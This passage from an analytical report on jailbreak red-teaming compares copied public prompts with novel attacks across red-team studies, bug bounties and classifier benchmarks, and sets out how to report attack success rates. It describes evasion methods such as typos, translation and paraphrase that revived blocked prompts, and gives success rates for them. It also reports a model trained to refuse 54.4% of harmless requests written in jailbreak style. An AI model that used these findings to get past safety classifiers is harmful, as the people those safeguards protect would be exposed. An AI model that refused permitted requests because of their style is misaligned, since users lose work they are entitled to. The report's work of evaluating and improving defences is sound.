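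The red-teamers worked on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request and could exchange several messages with the model. If the first attempt only partly succeeded, a second red-teamer tried the request without seeing that attempt. A third did the same if a reviewer rejected what the others had called a success. This kept the red-teamers from copying each other's attempts on a given request, but they shared an employer and a list of tactics.

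The red-teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. At that speed, the red-teamers were probably drawing on tactics that had worked before.

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. The red-teamers commented on the design of each attack and chose the one tactic that best described it. These comments make the attacker's aim clearer than the text alone does, but a red-teamer can explain why a role play should work without mentioning where the idea came from.

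The list of tactics had grown over dozens of Scale AI's commercial projects. The projects shared one list, which suggests that red-teamers used many of the same tactics on different clients' models. Since the list grew, the projects must also have turned up some tactics that weren't on it yet, though these may already have been known outside the company.

The published attacks' fit with the list is weak evidence of how original they were, because the red-teamers had to choose one of its tactics. Someone with an unusual idea would have picked the nearest match, and someone who combined three tactics could record only one.

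Conversations also make copying harder to detect. A red-teamer may open with a well-known tactic, but the later messages depend on how the model replies, so two people who use the same tactic will soon be writing different texts.

### Paying for public jailbreaks

Software bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. That rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because it is hard to tell from the wording of two prompts whether they exploit the same weakness. Anthropic excluded 28 reports from its first results, with no separate category for duplicates. Some of the 17 "not applicable" reports might have been duplicates, but Sharma and colleagues give no further breakdown.

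Anthropic's later rules, in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), do mention originality. They offer up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak", but the page doesn't define "novel". It could mean that nobody has published the jailbreak, or only that nobody has reported it to Anthropic.

The second reading is plausible because one of the programme's other aims is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. Anthropic had already begun accepting such reports in May 2025, according to an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It asked for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that people had found on social media or forums. Someone who reports a prompt from a Discord server relies entirely on public material, but may still tell the developer something it didn't know.

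A public prompt that works is arguably more urgent than a private one, because anyone who finds it can use it. It makes more sense for a developer to accept both kinds than to reject every published prompt as unoriginal, which would give bounty hunters a reason to ignore the attacks that criminals could copy most easily. The developer can record the two kinds separately so that nobody later mistakes a collection of forum prompts for a sample of attacks that experts invented.

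Bounty rewards also influence how much people invent. For its later campaigns, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered only a few questions. It added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail of an unprotected model's answer. These changes reward broader attacks and more detailed answers, so a bounty hunter with a half-working attack from a known family will often earn more by improving it than by starting again with a new idea.

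Cunningham and colleagues say that Anthropic also began requiring participants to document how they developed their attacks. These accounts could show whether a bounty hunter started from a public template, a published paper or an earlier attack of their own. The paper reports how long the attacks took to develop but not what they were based on.

### Skill or a harder target

Experts may submit fewer copied prompts because they are better at inventing attacks, or because the copied prompts they try no longer work. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. In Anthropic's first bounty, experienced people tried public templates, but the best-known ones were not among the successful attacks. At Scale AI, a similarly experienced group attacked a small model without classifiers and usually succeeded within 15 minutes. They didn't need to invent attacks because tactics they already knew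 worked.

The open challenge supports the same explanation. Anthropic didn't select its participants for skill, yet the successful ones used much the same techniques as the bounty hunters, presumably because both groups faced similar classifiers.

People also don't need to be experts to think of something new, as beginners showed with 2023 models in Yu and colleagues' study. But a new idea won't necessarily get past several layers of defence.

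Skill probably matters more for the second. Participants in the bounty on the third system in the table above found no jailbreak that got it to answer every question in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. The target was the same, so the difference came from the attackers, but it could have been their time or tools rather than their skill.

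Red-teamers seem to stop submitting copied public prompts when the target is hardened, while their skill and patience determine whether they submit anything new instead. A developer who hires excellent red-teamers to attack a weakly protected model may therefore get mostly old techniques. To separate the effect of hardening from that of skill, an organiser could give experts and newcomers the same two targets, one hardened and one not, and compare all their attempts with dated public prompts.

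### How publishing only the successes distorts the picture

Developers mostly publish attacks that succeeded, and this alone can make experts look original. As with the agent contests, failed copies drop out of the published record, and hardening the target makes more copies fail. Suppose a team makes nine copied attempts for every new one. If both kinds succeed equally often, 10% of its successes are new. If the developer then hardens the model so that a new attack is 20 times as likely to succeed as a copied one, and the team keeps the same mix of attempts, new successes outnumber copied ones by 20 to 9, so about 69% of its successes are new.

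Sharma and colleagues measured failed attacks as well as successful ones, which is rare. They tried a random 10% of the queries from their bounty on several versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model without classifiers, but only 0.5% did with both classifiers on, a reduction of about 96%. A reader who sees only the attacks that beat the full system therefore sees a small and unusual part of what people tried. If public prompts made up a large share of the queries, that reader would miss most of them.

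Even without safeguards, only about 16% of the queries succeeded. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information. Many of the failures were therefore heavily reworded questions, so a developer can't assume that every attempt outside the published successes was a copied template.

Scale AI's collection has been filtered at least twice. It contains only successful jailbreaks, and not all of those. The success rates imply roughly 700 conversations if each success produced one, but Li and colleagues published 537. They say they removed sensitive and export-controlled information, which may explain much of the difference.

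Secrecy can bias the record the other way by hiding the most original attacks. Participants in Anthropic's current bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed the weakness. Anthropic can publish the submissions itself, but it has good reason to withhold attacks that still work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues describe no longer get past the current classifiers.

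## Testing a model that was trained on the public prompts

A developer who trains a safeguard on public jailbreak prompts can expect it to block those prompts more often. But the developer can't tell from a single attack success rate whether the safeguard also blocks attacks that nobody has posted.

### How public prompts reach a safeguard

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of which automated crawlers collect from the web. Reddit threads and archived copies of JailbreakChat are ordinary web pages, so a crawler can pick them up without anyone deciding to train on jailbreaks. That any particular forum prompt entered the training data this way is an inference. The best evidence that this can happen is that an early version of Claude Opus 4 adopted a persona from published research transcripts.

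*PromptArmor* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 had memorised AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents. The test split each sample at a random point, gave the model the first part, and compared the model's continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations had a similarity above 0.6, the threshold for counting a sample as memorised. *PromptArmor* concludes that GPT-4.1 probably hadn't memorised the benchmark. But a model may have learned to recognise a text that it can't recite, so a low score doesn't rule out that the text was in the training data.

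Public prompts also enter models more deliberately, through safety training, and academic researchers have documented this in detail. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes a model trained on a mixture that included DAN prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. Much less is known about commercial models. *JailbreaksOverTime* states that providers incorporate existing jailbreaks into their safety training, but doesn't document which prompts they use. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* says that the developers of the leading models keep their safety training data closed, even when they publish the models.

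Classifiers are also trained on public prompts. According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, researchers typically train and test detectors on combinations of public datasets. Anthropic has said that it trained its own classifiers partly on synthetic attacks, which a model wrote from descriptions of known techniques. A classifier can therefore learn to detect a public technique even if its training data contains no public prompts.

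A developer who retrains a detector on recent traffic also picks up whatever templates users have pasted into its chatbot.

### What a model learns from a set of jailbreaks

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* built a training set called WildJailbreak, which contains about 262,000 prompts with model answers. Roughly 50,000 are plain harmful requests and 83,000 are harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The rest are harmless, including 79,000 written in the style of a jailbreak. To make the harmful jailbreaks, two language models rewrote plain requests using two to seven techniques picked at random from those found in users' chat logs. The set therefore contains the users' techniques more than their wording.

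The researchers then trained versions of the same small model, Llama 2 7B, on different mixtures of training data. The table shows how often three kinds of harmful prompt succeeded.

| Training data | Plain requests | DAN prompts | WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data with refusals removed | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| The same, plus older public safety data and DAN prompts | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% |
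| The same general data, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Adding the older public data cut the success rate of DAN prompts by more than half but hardly affected the WildJailbreak attacks. That data also included two other safety datasets, so neither result can be attributed to the DAN prompts in it alone. The paper suggests that those two datasets worked badly because their creators designed them for comparing pairs of answers, and the better answer in a pair isn't always good. That could explain why the model remained weak overall, but not why it improved so much more against DAN prompts than against anything else.

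The model trained on WildJailbreak did far better, and its resistance to DAN prompts shows that some of what it learned carried over to other attacks. Some of the techniques in the chat logs may have come from pasted forum templates, though, so DAN prompts were perhaps not entirely new to it. They still succeeded eight times as often as the WildJailbreak test attacks, which the researchers had kept out of the training data but had made with the same process as the training attacks. A developer who reported only the 1.7% success rate for WildJailbreak attacks would be reporting how often new prompts of a familiar kind succeed.

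A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. When the researchers trained a model on WildJailbreak without the harmless prompts, the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks fell to 0.2%, partly because the model had learned to recognise their style. But it also refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on the whole set.

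### How OpenAI's 2023 patch failed against small edits

OpenAI's response to the famous prompts of 2023 seems to have worked in a similar way. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5 on questions about 13 forbidden topics, with and without jailbreak prompts. The topics include legal advice and political lobbying, which is partly why the models answered so many questions without a jailbreak.

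| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from the 11 main groups | Prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

After the November update, 70.9% of the tested prompts from the main groups succeeded less than 10% of the time. A user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using one of the well-known jailbreaks. The blocked prompts failed even when the question in them was just 1 + 1, so Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. They couldn't see how it worked, but the refusal of such a harmless question is good evidence that the jailbreak template triggered it.

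Prompts from the smaller groups lost slightly less of their effectiveness, and three of them, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may have known less about the rarer prompts.

Small edits made many blocked prompts work again. Shen and colleagues added random typing errors, translated prompts into Chinese and back, and had a model paraphrase them. For the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7% with errors in 1% of the words, 77.8% with errors in 5%, and 85.7% with errors in 10%. Translation raised it to 60.0%, and the two kinds of paraphrase to 68.7% and 71.4%. Averaged over all the prompts, however, success rose from 10.3% to 38.8% with errors in 5% of the words but only to 27.9% with errors in 10%, presumably because some prompts became too garbled to work.

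These results are old, and current safeguards may cope much better with typing errors. But they make it harder to divide attacks into known and new. A template with 10% of its words changed has an edit-distance similarity of about 0.9 to the original. Anyone comparing the texts would call it a variant of a public prompt, but the 2023 safeguard often handled it as if it were new.

### How a detector kept up with the forums

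If most shared prompts are variants, a detector should be able to keep up with them without much human help. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this on ten months of dated prompts. Its fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

The researchers also tried self-training. The detector labelled each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct and retrained it. With the alarm threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. A detector retrained with correct human labels also caught 99.7%.

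Self-training can only work this well if each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones. Otherwise, the detector would label a new kind of attack as harmless and then learn from that label to let more of the same through. December's prompts can look different from February's, as long as the prompts changed gradually in between. One would expect such gradual change if people mostly write jailbreaks by editing ones they have seen.

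Self-training worked less well when it was done less often. In another test, the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. With a slightly looser threshold, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training but 95.6% with monthly self-training, about the same as without retraining (95.5%).

A continuously retrained detector also did badly on attacks from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which weren't in the dataset. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. The separate monitor that tests whether a template gets harmful answers with other payloads caught 40% and 59%, respectively.

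A red team's attacks may well be harder for a detector to keep up with. *JailbreaksOverTime* reuses a small set of templates and assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to beat it, whereas a bounty hunter is paid to beat it.

### Tests on prompts the classifiers had not seen

Researchers have since tested many more classifiers on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

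The comparison isn't quite fair, because accuracy also counts harmless prompts that a classifier correctly lets through. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through will look much better on the public set. The last two columns below show accuracy without the harmless prompts, calculated from Young's figures for each classifier's accuracy on all harmless prompts combined. They are ranges because Young doesn't list the results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

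| Classifier | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

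The published gap of 26 points disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which was bad at catching harmful prompts of both kinds. The gap remains large for the three classifiers with the best public scores.

Training on the public prompts would explain those three gaps, but so would the style of the new prompts. Many put a request in a business or research setting and contain no obviously harmful words. In one, somebody who claims to work for a supplier asks how to access the supplier database, which a classifier could reasonably let through. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed, and that the results can't prove the classifiers had seen the public prompts in training.

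*GuardNet* (2026) reports a worse failure. A detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but a score of 0 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence that the detector had memorised public prompts. But the detector could have scored 0 without memorising anything, because JailbreakBench seems to have tested a skill it wasn't built for. ProtectAI designed it to find prompt injections, while the JailbreakBench list consists of plain requests, half of them harmful. In a separate test by *When Benchmarks Lie*, the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests.

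A better way to test a classifier on unfamiliar prompts is to leave one dataset out of its training, as *When Benchmarks Lie* did. Its classifier takes a language model's internal state as input, and some of its datasets consist of contest submissions. The classifier flagged 99.5% of the test prompts from the password game Mosscap when its training data included other Mosscap submissions, and 79.4% when it included none. It flagged 71.4% of the submissions to the email contest LLMail-Inject when that contest was left out of training.

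These figures probably overstate how many of the contestants' attacks were new to a classifier trained on other public data, at least for Mosscap. Taken at face value, they put the share between a fifth and a third. Some Mosscap submissions are ordinary messages, so a classifier that flags 99.5% of all Mosscap submissions must be partly recognising the game instead of the attacks, and some of its later "misses" may be correct. The two Mosscap figures also come from different samples of submissions. The classifier still clearly did worse without examples from the contest, and none of seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets eliminated the difference.

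### What a mixed score measures

An attack success rate from a mixed set of attacks is an average of two rates. Suppose a red team makes $N$ attempts, and a share $q$ of them use attacks that the safeguard's training covered. If a fraction $k$ of these known attacks succeed, they produce $qNk$ successes. The other $(1-q)N$ attempts use new attacks. If a fraction $n$ of those succeed, they produce $(1-q)Nn$ successes. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the measured success rate:

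$$m = qk + (1-q)n.$$

All the numbers in the following examples are illustrative. With $q = 0.8$, $k = 1\%$ and $n = 20\%$,

$$m = 0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 4.8\%.$$

A customer who hears that 4.8% of attacks succeeded may not realise that one in five new attacks did. The customer can't calculate the success rate of new attacks from the 4.8% alone, because it also depends on what share of the attacks were known. With $k$ still at 1%, new attacks would have succeeded 8.6% of the time if half of the attacks were known, and 77% of the time if 95% were.

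The formula also shows how a developer can improve a score without making the model any safer against new attacks. Suppose known and new attacks both succeed 20% of the time, so $m$ is 20%. The developer then trains the model on the public prompts, which reduces $k$ to 1% but leaves $n$ at 20%. The measured rate falls by about three quarters, to 4.8%.

Comparisons between red teams have the same problem. A team that tests this model with 20% known attacks instead of 80% will report a success rate of 16.2%. It will seem far more skilled than the other team, even though the two teams' new attacks were equally likely to work.

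### Why two safeguards protect less than expected

The mixture matters even more when a developer relies on two safeguards. Suppose both have the rates above, so each lets through 4.8% of all attacks. Someone who assumes that their failures are independent and multiplies the overall rates would conclude that both fail on $0.048^2 \approx 0.23\%$ of attacks.

But if both learned from the same public prompts, both will be strong on known attacks and weak on new ones. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share of attacks that gets past both is

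$$qk^2 + (1-q)n^2 = 0.8 \times 0.01^2 + 0.2 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.81\%,$$

about three and a half times the first estimate. Nearly all of these attacks are new. The difference between the two results is

$$q(1-q)(n-k)^2,$$

so multiplying the overall rates is only safe if one group is empty or both groups are equally hard to stop.

The developer would do better to choose a second safeguard with a different weakness. Suppose the second one also lets through 4.8% of attacks overall but stops known attacks no better than new ones. The share that gets past both then returns to 0.23%, as long as the errors within each group are still independent. On its own, this safeguard would look no better than the other, and it would look worse on a test made up mostly of public prompts.

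Even assuming independence within each group is optimistic. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a strong jailbreak is more likely to transfer between two models that represent text in similar ways.

### When copied prompts belong in the test

Public prompts are still useful in a test because ordinary attackers copy them too. Somebody who wants a chatbot to write an abusive message will probably search for a jailbreak before inventing one. If a developer wants to know how often everyday misuse succeeds, the test should contain copies and variants in roughly the proportions that real users send them. A red team that submitted only original attacks would overestimate that rate. With the same illustrative rates, the correct estimate would be about 2% if 95% of real attacks were known ones.

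A developer also can't assume that a public prompt has stopped working. The classifiers that Young tested let through an average of 46% of the real-world jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023. Any developer using one of those classifiers would want to know that before worrying about more original attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that new techniques appear faster than people add them to the standard tests, so a set of known attacks also needs regular additions.

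The average matters much less for a determined attacker, who can keep trying and will drop the methods that fail. Suppose the attacker tries ten new attacks on the illustrative model, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. With ten known attacks at 1% each, it is about 10%. Real attempts by the same person aren't independent, but a developer worried about biological weapons should still care much more about $n$ than $m$.

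### Reporting known and new attacks separately

One test can meet both needs if the organiser compares the submissions with dated public prompts and reports the groups separately. Variants merit their own row because the 2023 results show that a safeguard can respond very differently to them than to exact copies. The table splits the earlier example this way.

| Illustrative group | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
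|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of public prompts | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Variants of public prompts | 300 | 7 | 2.3% |
| No match found | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

To fill in such a table, the organiser has to keep the failed attempts, use the same alarm threshold for every group, and apply the similarity measures described earlier. People should then check the borderline cases.

The right cutoff date for public prompts depends on what the organiser wants to measure. To measure the safeguard, the organiser should compare the submissions with prompts that were public when the safeguard's training data closed. A template posted a week later may be widely shared on Reddit by the time of the test and still be new to the safeguard. To measure how much the red team copied, the organiser should compare each submission with everything that was public on the day it was submitted. If a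 detector retrains every week, its training cutoff keeps moving, so the organiser would have to freeze one version for the test.

A public collection is only a substitute for the real training data. The developer can compare submissions with the training data, but outsiders usually can't, and a developer has an interest in classifying successful attacks as rare and unusual. As a compromise, the developer could do the matching and let an independent auditor check a sample. This takes staff time and requires the developer to trust the auditor with both the training data and the attacks.

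Screening also makes mistakes, which can hide the weakness it is meant to reveal. Suppose that submitters had rewritten 160 of the 800 known attacks in the example so thoroughly that the screening counted them as new. If those attacks still succeeded 1% of the time, the "new" group would have 360 attempts and about 42 successes, a success rate of 11.6% instead of 20%. An organiser who pays extra for new attacks gives submitters a reason to rewrite known ones. Prompts that circulate only in private groups cause the same error even if nobody rewrites them, because the screening has nothing to match them with.

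Splitting the results also leaves fewer attacks in each group, so each success rate is less certain. In the example, 40 successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of roughly 15% to 26%. A small bounty might produce only 20 new attacks, and four successes among those would be compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%. Even these ranges are too narrow if one person made most of the attempts with slight changes to the same prompt. The organiser should report how many people and separate templates each success rate is based on.

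If the organiser publishes the new attacks, other researchers can check the classification, but developers can train on them, and the next test will need a fresh set. Young withheld the detailed templates of the new prompts to prevent misuse, which should keep them useful for longer but makes it harder for others to check how new they were.
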